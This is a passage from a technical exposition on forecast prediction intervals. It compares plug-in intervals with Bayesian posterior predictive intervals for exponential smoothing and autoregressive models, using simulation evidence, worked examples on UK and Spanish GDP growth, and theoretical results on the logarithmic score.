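\ell_t=\ell_{t-1}+b_{t-1}+\alpha_1\varepsilon_t,\qquad b_t=b_{t-1}+\alpha_2\varepsilon_t,\qquad c_t=c_{t-m}+\alpha_3\varepsilon_t.
$$

Here $m$ is the number of seasons in a year and $\varepsilon_t$ is a random shock. The three smoothing constants $\alpha_1,\alpha_2,\alpha_3$ determine how much of each shock lasts. If all three are zero, the series is a straight line plus a fixed seasonal pattern. If $\alpha_1$ is 0.8, 80% of each shock stays in the level permanently.

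### A simulation with seasonal data

Snyder and colleagues generated their data from this model, so choosing the wrong model could not have caused any shortfall they found. They varied the length of the series (16, 36 or 72 observations, with 16 for quarterly data only), the size of the seasonal swing, the standard deviation of the shocks and the smoothing constants. This gave 36 scenarios for quarterly data and 24 for monthly data. In each scenario they simulated ten series and forecast every period of the next two years, using intervals with nominal coverage of 90%, 95% and 99%.

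Snyder and colleagues compared the plug-in interval with three others. The heuristic interval comes from a textbook formula. The linear approximation adds a variance term for error in the smoothing constants but treats the shock variance as known. The Bayesian simulation draws the smoothing constants and the shock variance from an approximate posterior, simulates future values for each draw, and takes the interval from those values. It leaves out uncertainty about the starting level, growth rate and seasonal factors, which they fixed at values calculated from the first three years of data.

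Their coverage index is actual coverage as a percentage of nominal coverage. An index of 80 for a 95% interval means the interval contains 76% of outcomes. The table gives averages over all horizons and nominal levels.

| Data | Observations | Heuristic | Plug-in | Linear approximation | Bayesian simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly | 16 | 65 | 68 | 84 | 89 |
| Quarterly | 36 | 81 | 83 | 89 | 91 |
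| Quarterly | 72 | 90 | 92 | 95 | 95 |
| Monthly | 36 | 41 | 76 | 83 | 96 |
| Monthly | 72 | 76 | 90 | 93 | 95 |

With 36 observations, the plug-in intervals fell short by 17% of their nominal coverage in quarterly data and by 24% in monthly data. Part of the difference probably arises because a monthly model has 16 unknowns to estimate from those observations (thirteen free starting values and three smoothing constants), while a quarterly model has eight (five and three). The Bayesian simulation removed about half of the quarterly shortfall and most of the monthly one.

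The Bayesian intervals for short monthly series had an average coverage of 96%, but many of them were individually poorly calibrated. Half had coverage of 100%, which is above their nominal level, and others were too narrow. Among the plug-in intervals for the same series, 11% had coverage of 100%. Averaging over the posterior brought overall coverage close to nominal, but a user with one series could still get an interval that was much too wide.

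In quarterly data, the plug-in index fell from 88 one quarter ahead to 78 by the sixth quarter and stayed there, while the Bayesian index fell from 97 to 88 by the eighth. In monthly data, the plug-in index fell from 82 to 77 by the third month but had recovered to 88 after two years. Snyder and colleagues do not explain the recovery. It may partly reflect intervals that were far too wide. An overestimate of $\alpha_2$ makes every shock change the growth rate permanently, and the effect builds up with the horizon. At two years, 22% of the monthly plug-in intervals had coverage of 100%, compared with almost none at one month.

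The smoothing constants mattered as well. The quarterly plug-in index was 86 when all three were zero and 76 when $\alpha_1$ was 0.8. In the second case even the Bayesian index was only 86. The results changed little with the size of the shocks or of the seasonal swing, or when a fifth of the shocks had twice the usual standard deviation.

Each row of the table averages results from 120 simulated series, with only ten per scenario. The intervals from one series tend to err together because they share the same parameter estimates. If the index varied between series with a standard deviation of 25 points, each average would have a standard error of about 2.3 points. The 21-point difference between the plug-in and Bayesian methods at 16 observations is much too large to be chance, especially as both methods were applied to the same series. A difference of one or two points could be chance, and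 results for a single scenario would be very unreliable.

### A parallel from outside time series

The same problem arises in spatial statistics. A Gaussian process models an unknown function whose values at nearby points are correlated, and its correlation lengths determine how quickly the correlation fades in each direction. In *Optimal Compromise Between Incompatible Conditional Probability Distributions*, Muré (2017) simulated 500 functions of three variables for each of five sets of correlation lengths. He observed each function at 30 random points and predicted it at 100 others.

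Nominal 95% intervals contained 88% to 90% of the values when Muré plugged in the maximum-likelihood correlation lengths, and 94% to 95% when he averaged over a posterior built from default priors. Plugging in the peak of that posterior gave 90% to 92%, so a better single estimate recovered less than half of the shortfall. All of these intervals already used a t distribution to allow for the unknown variance, so the plug-in shortfall came from the three correlation lengths alone.

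The maximum-likelihood intervals were only 6% to 8% shorter, on average, than intervals based on the true parameters. Shortening a correctly centred normal interval by 8% would reduce its coverage from 95% to about 93%. The rest of the loss in coverage occurred because the intervals were slightly off-centre, or were much too short for some data sets and too long for others. To make up for this, the posterior intervals had to be 8% to 16% longer than intervals based on the true parameters.

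### What happens on real series

With real data, the model itself may also be wrong. Hyndman, Koehler and colleagues applied a family of models that includes additive Holt-Winters to series from the M and M3 forecasting competitions in *A state space framework for automatic forecasting using exponential smoothing methods* (2000; journal version 2002). According to Hyndman's later summary on his blog, Hyndsight, nominal 95% intervals contained between 71% and 87% of the outcomes in data held back from the fitting.

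That shortfall of 8 to 24 percentage points reflects errors in the choice of model and changes in the process, as well as estimation error. The simulation by Snyder and colleagues suggests that estimation error could account for a substantial part of it. Their 95% plug-in intervals covered about 76% of outcomes in quarterly data and 78% in monthly data, even though the model was right. But the quarterly average includes series of only 16 observations, and many competition series are longer or need simpler models, so we can't use the two sets of figures to calculate how much each source contributes.

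An older study of the 1,001 M-competition series, *Confidence intervals. An empirical investigation of the series in the M-competition*, found that for most series, horizons and methods, the share of observations outside the intervals was close to the nominal figure during fitting but much higher in forecasting. An analyst therefore cannot check a forecast interval by counting how many past observations would have fallen inside it, because the parameters were fitted to those observations.

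*Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (freerangestats.info, 2016) used simulated data to separate the effect of estimating coefficients from the effect of choosing a model's terms. It simulated 10,000 series from an ARIMA(1,1,1) model, in which the change from one period to the next depends on the previous change, the current shock and the previous shock. Each model was fitted to 90 observations and used to forecast the next ten. When the software was given the correct terms and only had to estimate their coefficients, coverage was just below nominal. When it also had to choose the terms, coverage was clearly lower and got worse with the horizon. For a model with two coefficients and 90 observations, choosing the terms therefore reduced coverage more than estimating the coefficients did.

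### The case that estimation error is minor

Some econometricians think forecasters should worry more about other sources of error. Hendry and Clements (2001), in *Economic Forecasting*, list nine sources of forecast error, including estimation, misspecification, bad data and shifts in the process. They conclude from theory, simulations and forecasting records that the most harmful is a shift in the deterministic terms, the intercepts and trends that determine where a forecast settles. Such a shift usually makes successive forecasts wrong in the same direction. They also use these shifts to explain why simple methods that adapt quickly often beat elaborate models in forecasting competitions.

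The effect of estimation is often small. Hendry (2008), in *The Econometrics of Macroeconomic Forecasting*, measures it by the same average factor as in the normal regression, $1+k/n$. With three coefficients and fifty observations, the variance of a one-step forecast error rises by 6%, so the interval should be 3% wider. This effect shrinks as data accumulate, but the error from a wrong model or a structural break does not.

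Castle and Hendry (2008), in *Forecasting using Economic Systems in Uncertain Environments*, illustrate the contrast with an AR(1) series of 40 observations, a coefficient of 0.8 and a mean of zero. Estimating the coefficient barely widened the intervals. Even when the true coefficient dropped to 0.4 just as the forecasts began, the forecasts were only slightly worse. Castle and Hendry then added a constant of 10 to the model, which puts its long-run mean at $10/(1-0.8)=50$. The same drop in the coefficient then moves the mean to about 17. Starting from 50, the old model predicts 50 for the next period, while the new process gives 30 on average. With a shock variance of 10, that error of 20 is more than six standard deviations, too large for any reasonable allowance for parameter uncertainty to cover.

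This is a convincing account of forecast failure, which Hendry and Clements define as a significant deterioration compared with what the forecaster expected. But an interval can be badly calibrated without failing in that sense. In the regression with six coefficients and thirty observations, a nominal 95% interval misses 12% of the time. No single miss will look like a disaster, but someone who uses such an interval to set a reserve or stock level will run short more than twice as often as planned.

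Hendry and Clements also rank badly estimated intercepts and trends among the next most serious problems, because an error in the estimated mean affects a forecast the same way as a shift in the true mean. Castle and Hendry's first example has no mean to estimate. By the large-sample formulas for an AR(1), estimating only the coefficient adds about 4% to the noise variance five steps ahead. Estimating the mean as well raises the figure to about 16%, which would make the interval 7% or 8% wider. The mean matters still more in more persistent series. With a coefficient of 0.9, thirty observations and a ten-step horizon, it accounts for about three quarters of the variance added by parameter estimation.

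An estimated trend can do more damage than an estimated mean. Hyndsight gives the example of a random walk with drift, in which each value equals the previous one plus a constant $c$ and a shock. The estimate of $c$ is the average of the $n-1$ observed changes, and any error in it counts again at every step, so the variance of the forecast error is

$$
\sigma^2\left(h+\frac{h^2}{n-1}\right).
$$

The first term in the brackets is the noise and the second is the parameter term, which is $h/(n-1)$ times as large. Hyndsight simulated 50 observations and forecast 40 steps ahead. At that horizon the parameter term is 82% as large as the noise term, so the correct interval is 35% wider than the plug-in interval. Even with $\sigma$ known, a plug-in 95% interval would contain the outcome only about 85% of the time. Two functions in the same forecasting package gave different intervals for these data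 because only one included the uncertainty about $c$.

Structural change can also make estimation error worse. If two explanatory variables have always moved together, the data contain little information about their separate effects. This does not harm the forecast while they keep moving together, but when they diverge, the forecast depends on coefficients that the data hardly determined. In one of Hendry's examples, with 100 observations, such a change doubles the variance of the forecast error even though the true coefficients stay the same.

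### Parameter and model uncertainty compared

Petropoulos, Hyndman and Bergmeir (2018) made the most direct comparison on real data in *Exploring the sources of uncertainty*, where they studied bagging on 4,004 series from the M and M3 competitions. Bagging creates artificial versions of a series by resampling its irregular part. The forecaster fits a model to each version, of which there were 99 in this study, and averages the forecasts.

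Petropoulos and colleagues isolated parameter uncertainty by keeping the model chosen for the original series, estimating its parameters from each artificial version, and averaging the resulting forecasts for the original data. They isolated model uncertainty by selecting a model for each artificial version, fitting each selected model to the original data, and weighting its forecast by how often it had been selected. The table shows the average percentage error of the point forecasts.

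| Model family | One model, one set of parameters | Averaged over parameters | Averaged over models | Full bagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing | 13.90 | 13.76 | 13.65 | 13.70 |
| ARIMA | 14.71 | 14.45 | 13.99 | 14.04 |

Averaging over models helped more for both exponential smoothing and ARIMA, and did slightly better than full bagging. On the short yearly M3 series, averaging over parameters reduced the error of exponential smoothing from 17.11% to 16.56%, the best result of any strategy tested, but raised that of ARIMA from 17.12% to 18.06%. The shorter the yearly series, the worse ARIMA with averaged parameters did relative to the single model, perhaps because parameters estimated from resampled short series can be very erratic.

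The study measured the accuracy of point forecasts and did not compare intervals, so it does not show how much of the shortfall in coverage comes from parameter uncertainty. For independent normal data, the exact and plug-in intervals have the same centre, so a comparison of their point forecasts would show no gain from allowing for parameter uncertainty, however far the plug-in interval fell short. The study does show that a forecaster who wants a better central forecast should usually start with the choice of model.

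### When the correction is worth making

Chatfield considers plug-in intervals usually adequate, but warns that the effect of estimating the parameters may not be trivial with fewer than about 50 observations, especially for models with many parameters and at long horizons. The table below shows how much wider, in percent, intervals from some simple models should be to allow for error in the estimated coefficients. The figures for the autoregressions are based on large-sample variances and are averaged over the possible last values of the series.

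| Model | n = 30, 1 step | n = 30, 10 steps | n = 100, 1 step | n = 100, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR(1), φ = 0.5, mean estimated | 3% | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| AR(1), φ = 0.9, mean estimated | 3% | 19% | 1% | 6% |
| Random walk, drift estimated | 2% | 16% | less than 1% | 5% |

A persistent series with a hundred observations needs a larger correction ten steps ahead than a less persistent one with thirty. All the corrections are small one step ahead. The table leaves out error in the estimated shock variance and the downward bias in $\hat\phi$, so it understates the correction, especially for the persistent autoregression.

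The number of parameters matters most when it is large relative to the length of the series, as in the normal regression. Seasonal models have many parameters, and the low coverage that Snyder and colleagues found with 36 monthly observations suggests that intervals from such models may be too narrow when the series is short.

How much the correction matters also depends on which part of the forecast distribution people use. The next table shows the same regression calculation, with thirty observations and average leverage, for intervals with different nominal miss rates.

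| Nominal miss rate | Actual, 1 coefficient | Actual, 6 coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52% | 59% |
| 10% | 12% | 19% |
| 1% | 1.9% | 4.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.3% |

With six coefficients, a plug-in interval with a nominal miss rate of 50% misses slightly more often than that, but one with a nominal rate of 0.1% misses about thirteen times as often as it should. Snyder and colleagues found the same pattern in their quarterly data. Averaged over the three sample sizes, plug-in intervals missed about 31% of the time when the nominal rate was 10%, 24% when it was 5%, and 14% when it was 1%.

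An analyst who wants a rough range for next year's growth from forty observations loses little by leaving out the correction for parameter uncertainty. But a shop needs the correction if it uses three years of monthly sales to set a stock level that demand should exceed only once in a hundred months, because demand may exceed the plug-in level many times as often.

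## Computing a posterior predictive distribution for an autoregression

An autoregression with normal shocks has an exact posterior under one common prior, so an analyst can average over the parameters without approximating their distribution. Helske and Nyblom use this case to build prediction intervals for short series. They choose priors based on the long-run coverage of the resulting intervals, not on beliefs about the economy, an approach known as objective Bayes.

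### The posterior

In regression form, an AR(p) model is

$$
y_t = c + \phi_1 y_{t-1} + \dots + \phi_p y_{t-p} + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \varepsilon_t \sim N(0,\sigma^2).
$$

For an AR(1), the constant $c$ equals $\mu(1-\phi)$. Helske and Nyblom take the first $p$ observations as given, which leaves $m$ observations to explain. Write $\beta$ for the vector $(c,\phi_1,\dots,\phi_p)$, $Y$ for the $m$ observations, and $X$ for the matrix whose rows contain a 1 and the $p$ preceding values. The conditional likelihood, so called because it treats the starting values as fixed, is

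$$
L(\beta,\sigma) \propto \sigma^{-m}\exp\!\left(-\frac{(Y-X\beta)'(Y-X\beta)}{2\sigma^2}\right).
$$

The sum of squares in the exponent splits into two parts:

$$
(Y-X\beta)'(Y-X\beta) = \nu s^2 + (\beta-\hat\beta)'X'X(\beta-\hat\beta).
$$

Here $\hat\beta$ is the least-squares estimate, $\nu=m-p-1$ is the number of observations minus the number of coefficients, and $s^2$ is the sum of squared residuals divided by $\nu$. The first part does not depend on $\beta$, and the second measures how much the fit worsens as $\beta$ moves away from $\hat\beta$.

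The prior is proportional to $1/\sigma$. It is flat in the coefficients and in $\log\sigma$, so a shock standard deviation between 1 and 2 is as likely beforehand as one between 2 and 4. Multiplying this prior by the likelihood gives the posterior:

$$
\frac{\nu s^2}{\sigma^2}\,\Big|\,Y \sim \chi^2_\nu, \qquad \beta \mid \sigma, Y \sim N\!\big(\hat\beta,\ \sigma^2 (X'X)^{-1}\big).
$$

The scaled inverse of the variance has a chi-square distribution. Given $\sigma$, the coefficients are normally distributed around the least-squares estimates, with the covariance matrix that ordinary regression software prints.

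These formulas are exact even though the explanatory variables are earlier values of the series, because a Bayesian calculation holds the data, including $X$, fixed. In repeated samples from an autoregression, $\hat\beta$ follows the same normal distribution around the true $\beta$ only approximately, because each shock becomes part of the explanatory variables in later periods. The resulting intervals therefore have exact posterior probability, but establishing their long-run coverage requires simulation.

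### One step ahead

Let $x$ contain a 1 and the latest $p$ observations. The next value is $x'\beta$ plus a new shock. Given $\sigma$, both are normal, so the next value is normal with mean $x'\hat\beta$ and variance $\sigma^2(1+\ell)$, where $\ell = x'(X'X)^{-1}x$ is the leverage of the forecast point. The posterior of $\sigma$ is that of $s\sqrt{\nu/q}$, where $q$ has a chi-square distribution with $\nu$ degrees of freedom. Substituting this for $\sigma$ gives

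$$
y_{n+1} = x'\hat\beta + s\sqrt{1+\ell}\;\frac{Z}{\sqrt{q/\nu}},
$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable independent of $q$. The last fraction is the definition of a t variable with $\nu$ degrees of freedom. The 90% posterior predictive interval is therefore

$$
x'\hat\beta \pm t_{0.95,\nu}\; s\sqrt{1+\ell}.
$$

This is the regression interval. It corrects the plug-in interval in the same three ways as the interval for independent normal data. The table uses the forty hypothetical growth rates, with $\hat\mu=2.5$, $\hat\phi=0.5$, $\hat\sigma=2$ and latest growth of 2.1 per cent. One observation serves as the starting value, so $m$ is 39 and $\nu$ is 37.

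| What the factor allows for | Plug-in value | Value in the t interval | Effect on width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downward bias in the estimate of σ | 2.00 | s = 2.05 | 2.7% |
| Remaining uncertainty about σ | 1.645 | t = 1.687 | 2.6% |
| Uncertainty about the coefficients | 1 | √(1 + ℓ) = 1.013 | 1.3% |

Together they widen the interval by about 7%, from [−1.0, 5.6] to [−1.2, 5.8]. If the latest growth rate had been −5% and the estimates had been the same, the leverage would be about 0.30 instead of 0.03, and the interval would be 20% wider than the plug-in interval.

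### Longer horizons

Two steps ahead, an AR(1) gives

$$
y_{n+2} = c + \phi c + \phi^2 y_n + \phi\,\varepsilon_{n+1} + \varepsilon_{n+2}.
$$

For fixed parameters this is still normal, but it contains $\phi^2$ and the product of $\phi$ with a future shock, so averaging over the posterior no longer produces a standard distribution. Broemeling and Land showed in 1984 that the joint density of the next $h$ values is a product of $h$ t densities, each conditional on the values before it. Finding the distribution of the last value alone requires integrating over all the others. Liu (1994), in *Multiperiod Bayesian Forecasts for AR Models*, calls this integration very time-consuming, especially at long horizons.

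Simulation avoids the integral. Helske and Nyblom's algorithm for a forecast $h$ steps ahead is as follows:

1. Draw $q_i$ from a chi-square distribution with $\nu$ degrees of freedom and set $\sigma_i^2=\nu s^2/q_i$.
2. Draw the coefficients $\beta_i$ from a normal distribution with mean $\hat\beta$ and covariance $\sigma_i^2(X'X)^{-1}$.
3. Run the autoregression forward $h$ steps with these coefficients and no further shocks. The result is the forecast mean $\hat y_i$.
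4. Compute the forecast standard deviation $\sigma_i v_i$, where $v_i^2 = 1+\psi_1^2+\dots+\psi_{h-1}^2$ and $\psi_j$ is the effect that a shock of one unit still has after $j$ steps.
5. Repeat these steps $N$ times and average the normal distribution functions:

$$
\bar P(b) = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \Phi\!\left(\frac{b-\hat y_i}{\sigma_i v_i}\right).
$$

6. Find the values of $b$ at which $\bar P(b)$ equals 0.05 and 0.95. They are the limits of the 90% interval.

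$\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function, so each term in the sum is the probability, under one set of parameters, that the future value is at most $b$.

One plausible draw for the forty growth rates has $\phi=0.7$, a long-run average of 3.0 and $\sigma=2.2$. Growth in the tenth year then has a mean of 2.97 and a standard deviation of 3.08, and the probability that it falls below the lower plug-in limit of −1.3% is 8.3%. Another plausible draw has $\phi=0.3$, an average of 2.2 and $\sigma=1.9$. Tenth-year growth then has a standard deviation of 1.99 and a 3.9% probability of falling below the same limit. The two probabilities average 6.1%, which is more than the 5% under the plug-in method, so the lower limit has to move down. An actual calculation averages thousands of draws.

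The flat prior allows values of $\phi$ above 1, for which forecasts explode. A few such draws have little effect on the quantiles, because each draw contributes a probability between 0 and 1, but they can greatly inflate the variance. With $m=30$, the variance of an AR(1) predictive distribution under this prior is infinite from the fourteenth step onwards, although its 5% and 95% points remain usable. An analyst should therefore solve for the quantiles rather than report a mean plus or minus a multiple of the standard deviation.

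Liu proposed a shortcut that needs no simulation. It fixes the autoregressive coefficients at their posterior means and treats the rest of the model as a regression, which gives a t distribution at every horizon. Liu proved that for one-step forecasts the shortcut's variance is never larger than the exact predictive variance, as expected when the coefficients are treated as known. In Liu's tests the difference was usually small at short horizons. But for 50 observations simulated with a coefficient of 1, the predictive distribution computed by simulation was skewed to the right, which a t distribution can't reproduce because it is symmetric.

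### Averaging distribution functions or sorting simulated values

*Sampling the Future* (Thompson and Miller, 1986) describes an earlier simulation method. It has the same first two steps, drawing the shock variance and then the coefficients, but it also draws the future shocks to simulate a complete path of the series. After 10,000 paths, the analyst sorts the simulated values for each date and finds the percentiles. The Bayesian simulation that Snyder and colleagues applied to seasonal data is an approximate extension of this method.

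Both methods converge to the same interval, but sorting converges more slowly. For a given limit $b$, a simulated future value only records whether it fell below $b$, a 0 or a 1. The law of total variance splits the variance of that record:

$$
\operatorname{Var}(\mathbf 1\{y_i\le b\}) = E\big[\Phi_i(1-\Phi_i)\big] + \operatorname{Var}(\Phi_i),
$$

where $\Phi_i$ is the probability that step 5 computes for draw $i$. The first term comes from the simulated shocks. Averaging the distribution functions removes it entirely, because the normal formula already gives the exact probability for each draw.

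Helske and Nyblom derive simulation standard errors for their prediction limits. With 100,000 draws, the standard error of the lower ten-step limit in their Spanish growth example is 0.006 percentage points. If the predictive distribution is roughly normal, sorting 100,000 simulated values would give a standard error of about 0.02, so that method would need roughly ten times as many draws for the same precision. For British growth, where parameter uncertainty is smaller, it would need about 25 times as many. Errors this small do not matter to users of a growth forecast, but the efficiency is useful when a study must compute thousands of intervals.

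The advantage also seems to carry over to harder models. In *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output*, Krüger, Lerch and colleagues (2016) compared the two approaches for Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of methods that draw dependent samples from a posterior with no formula. The variance argument above assumes independent draws, so it does not extend directly to dependent ones. In their simulations, however, averaging the distributions from 150 parameter draws typically came closer to the true predictive distribution than smoothing 20,000 simulated future values, as measured by the integrated squared difference between the distribution functions.

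Simulated paths are still necessary when the forecast distribution for fixed parameters has no formula, or when the question concerns several dates together. For example, the probability that growth will be negative in at least one of the next ten years depends on the joint distribution of the ten values, which cannot be recovered from their ten separate distributions. Sorting is then the natural method, and an analyst who needs more precision can simulate more paths.

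### Growth in the United Kingdom and Spain

Helske and Nyblom applied their algorithm to annual GDP growth in the United Kingdom and Spain. They fitted an AR(1) to the 40 growth rates from 1962 to 2001 and forecast the years 2002 to 2011. For the United Kingdom, the estimated coefficient was 0.35, the constant was 1.77 and the shock standard deviation was 1.93, which imply long-run average growth of 2.7 per cent. For Spain, the corresponding estimates were 0.65, 1.25 and 1.83, which imply long-run average growth of 3.6 per cent.

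The table gives their 90% limits. The coverage columns come from simulations in which they treated an AR(1) with the estimated coefficient as the true process.

| Forecast | Plug-in limits | Uniform-prior limits | Plug-in coverage | Uniform-prior coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 1 year | −0.32 to 6.04 | −0.45 to 6.16 | 88.3% | 90.0% |
| UK, 10 years | −0.69 to 6.09 | −0.96 to 6.39 | 88.1% | 90.6% |
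| Spain, 1 year | 0.62 to 6.65 | 0.50 to 6.77 | 88.1% | 89.9% |
| Spain, 10 years | −0.40 to 7.52 | −1.07 to 8.01 | 85.0% | 89.2% |

One year ahead, the Bayesian intervals are 4% wider than the plug-in intervals in both countries. Ten years ahead, they are 8% wider for the United Kingdom and 15% wider for Spain. Spain's lower limit moves by 0.67 points and its upper limit by 0.49, so increasing the plug-in variance without moving the centre would not have given the same interval.

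The large-sample formulas give a rough breakdown of the 15%. Error in Spain's estimated average accounts for about 6% and the t quantile for nearly 3%. Most of the rest comes from uncertainty about how persistent Spanish growth is. The estimated coefficient is 0.65, with a standard error of about 0.12. If the true value is 0.77, the ten-year standard deviation is 19% larger, but if the true value is 0.53, the standard deviation is only 10% smaller. Because the increase is larger than the decrease, averaging over the posterior raises the variance. A forecaster who added only a term for the uncertain forecast mean would miss this part.

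Ten annual outcomes from one country are too few to show which method is better calibrated. At the ten-year coverage rates for Spain, the plug-in intervals would miss an average of 1.5 outcomes in ten and the Bayesian intervals 1.1. Growth in 2009 fell well below the lower limits of both methods in both countries. This was a failure of the model that accounting for parameter uncertainty could not have prevented.

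### Coverage with about thirty observations

The main evidence for the method comes from simulations in which each series had 30 observations after the starting values and the nominal coverage was 90%. Helske and Nyblom generated 50,000 series for each choice of coefficients. They used only 50 parameter draws per series because most of the variation in coverage comes from differences between series. An analyst with a single series should use far more draws.

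For one-step-ahead forecasts from an AR(1), the t interval's coverage was very close to the nominal 90% over most of the range of the coefficient. It was slightly above 90% for negative coefficients and fell to 89.4% when the coefficient was 0.9. The plug-in interval's coverage stayed below 88% throughout. The regression formula gives 87.7% for a model with two coefficients and thirty observations, so here it approximates the coverage well for autoregressions too.

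That comparison makes the plug-in method look better than it otherwise would, because Helske and Nyblom's plug-in interval uses $s$, which corrects for the number of coefficients, instead of the maximum-likelihood $\hat\sigma$. With $\hat\sigma$, an interval from thirty observations would be another 3% narrower, and its one-step coverage would drop by about another percentage point.

They also tried nine AR(2) models at horizons of up to ten steps, and in all nine the coverage of the Bayesian intervals was closer to the nominal 90% than that of the plug-in intervals. In models that oscillate or have short memory, Bayesian coverage was at or slightly above 90%, while plug-in coverage was clearly below it. In the oscillating models, plug-in coverage changed little with the horizon.

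Persistent series were harder. When autocorrelation died out slowly, as in an AR(2) with coefficients of 1.4 and −0.45, every method fell short of 90% coverage. The plug-in intervals fell far short, especially at long horizons, and the Bayesian intervals by much less. An AR(1) with a coefficient of 0.9 showed the same pattern. These models are close to a unit root, the boundary at which shocks stop dying away.

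The Bayesian shortfall comes from how the estimates behave near that boundary. Well inside the stationary region, estimates scatter around the true coefficients roughly as the posterior does around the estimates, so posterior probability and coverage nearly agree. Near a unit root, the estimates are skewed and too low on average. With a true coefficient of 0.9 and thirty observations, a typical estimate is about 0.78, and a flat prior centres the posterior there. The posterior then gives 0.9, about one standard error higher, the same weight as 0.66. Averaging over the posterior therefore allows for the spread of the estimates but doesn't correct their bias. Intervals based on Jeffreys's prior and a reference prior for the AR(1), which both favour coefficients near the boundary, came slightly closer to 90% coverage in these cases.

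The method helps less with longer series. With 100 observations, a coefficient of 0.5 and a horizon of ten steps, plug-in coverage was already roughly nominal. Helske and Nyblom do not give a general length above which the plug-in method is safe, because that length also depends on the horizon, the order of the model and the coefficients. They recommend their method as a default because it takes little computing and is hardly ever worse.

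That recommendation applies to autoregressions. *Improved Prediction Intervals for ARIMA Processes and Structural Time Series*, the manual for Helske's R package (Helske, 2023), says that plug-in intervals often do relatively well in structural models, such as the local level model, and sometimes beat a Bayesian method with a uniform prior on the logarithms of the standard deviations. The manual's reasons are that the plug-in method for these models already allows for the unknown starting level, and that uncertainty about moving-average terms matters less than uncertainty about autoregressive ones.

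The assumption that shocks are normal seems to matter less. When Helske and Nyblom drew shocks from two heavier-tailed distributions but still computed the intervals as if shocks were normal, coverage usually fell by about one percentage point or less. They tried this only for a few AR(1) and AR(2) models.

### Why averaging is optimal under the logarithmic score

The logarithmic score evaluates a whole forecast distribution, whereas coverage concerns only the two ends of an interval. The score is minus the logarithm of the forecast density at the observed value, so lower is better. If the prior and the model are correct, the posterior predictive distribution has the lowest expected score of any forecast based on the same data.

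The proof takes one line. Suppose an analyst issues the density $f$. Under the prior and the model, the future value given the data has density $p(y\mid y_{1:n})$, the posterior predictive. The expected score of $f$ therefore exceeds that of $p$ by

$$
\int p(y\mid y_{1:n})\,\log\frac{p(y\mid y_{1:n})}{f(y)}\,dy \;\ge\; 0.
$$

This integral is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is zero only when $f$ and $p$ are the same, so any plug-in density that differs from $p$ has a worse expected score than $p$.

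That result assumes the analyst's prior. Aitchison proved a stronger result in 1975, which Brown, George and Xu (2008) restate in *Admissible predictive density estimation*. For a normal distribution with unknown mean and known variance, the predictive density from a flat prior has a smaller average divergence from the true density than the maximum-likelihood plug-in does, whatever the true mean, so a forecaster who rejects the prior still has a reason to use the predictive density.

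The formulas for this case show how large the gain is. George, Liang and Xu (2006), in *Improved minimax predictive densities under Kullback–Leibler loss*, give the two forecasts explicitly. Both are normal and centred on the estimate. The plug-in has only the variance of the noise, while the predictive density adds the variance of the estimate. If $r$ is the ratio of the second variance to the first, the average divergence from the truth is

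$$
\text{plug-in: } \frac r2, \qquad\qquad \text{predictive: } \tfrac12\log(1+r).
$$

The figure for the predictive density is smaller than the figure for the plug-in density whenever $r$ is positive. For a forecast of the next observation from 30 independent ones, $r$ is 1/30 and the figures are nearly equal, at 0.0164 and 0.0167. For a random walk with an estimated drift, fitted to 50 observations and forecast 40 steps ahead, $r$ is 0.82 and the figures are 0.30 and 0.41. In that case, the geometric mean of the predictive density at the value that occurs is about 12% higher than that of the plug-in density.

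Estimating the variance as well makes the gain larger in short series. For thirty independent normal observations, the average divergence is 0.040 for the maximum-likelihood plug-in and 0.034 for the t distribution from the $1/\sigma$ prior. Both values are again the same whatever the true parameters are. Kuboki, citing Aitchison and a 1977 paper by Murray, notes that in other models too, the plug-in often does worse than a vague-prior predictive density at all parameter values.

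When the variance is known, some other forecast beats any given plug-in forecast that uses the data, even one with a better estimate of the mean. Brown and colleagues prove that in this problem every forecast that no other can beat across all true means is a Bayesian predictive density, possibly from a prior that does not integrate to one. George and colleagues point out that a Bayesian predictive density is a plug-in density only if the prior puts all its weight on a single value, and a forecast from such a prior ignores the data.

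The flat prior cannot be beaten in this sense when there are one or two unknown means, but with three or more, priors that pull the estimates towards a common point do better for every set of true means. These theorems concern independent normal data. For autoregressions, the support for averaging comes from simulations and from the first result, which holds only if the prior and the model are correct.

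### What the coverage guarantee amounts to

Bayesian 90% intervals contain the future value exactly 90% of the time, on average over parameters drawn from the prior. Each interval has a 90% posterior probability of containing the future value given its data set, so the average over data sets is also 90%. Averaging coverage over parameter values drawn from the prior gives the same overall probability.

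The prior proportional to $1/\sigma$ does not integrate to one, so we cannot draw parameters from it. *Interval estimation in the presence of nuisance parameters. 1. Bayesian approach* handles a constant prior by averaging coverage over a finite range and then letting the range grow. This limit is of little use for an autoregression, because as the range of $\phi$ widens, almost all the weight goes to explosive processes that no economist would fit to growth rates. Even if the average coverage were exactly 0.9, we could not infer anything from it about coverage at $\phi=0.9$.

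The coverage of Helske and Nyblom's intervals can fall below the nominal level, since one-step coverage is 89.4% when the coefficient is 0.9. Datta, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Bayesian prediction with approximate frequentist validity*, characterize the priors for which posterior probability and coverage agree approximately in large samples. Because that result is for large samples, coverage with thirty observations still needs to be checked by simulation.

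Two methods with nearly the same coverage can give different intervals for a single series. For Spain ten years ahead, the interval under Jeffreys's prior runs from −1.10% to 9.83%, while the upper limit under the uniform prior is 8.01%. In repeated samples from the fitted model, the two methods had coverage of 89.5% and 89.2%. Helske and Nyblom attribute the difference between the intervals to the first Spanish observation, which is far from the estimated average and which their version of Jeffreys's prior takes into account. Such differences average out across many simulated series, so an analyst with one series cannot choose between the intervals on coverage alone. Helske and Nyblom preferred the uniform prior here.

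An analyst can estimate coverage for a particular application by simulating from the fitted model, and Helske's package includes a function for this. The result depends on the estimated coefficients, which are usually too low in persistent series. For Spain, the bias formula suggests that the estimate of 0.65 is about 0.07 too low on average, and coverage would probably be worse if the true coefficient were 0.72. Repeating the simulation with a coefficient one or two standard errors higher would show how much worse.

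## Choosing a prior and using information from other series

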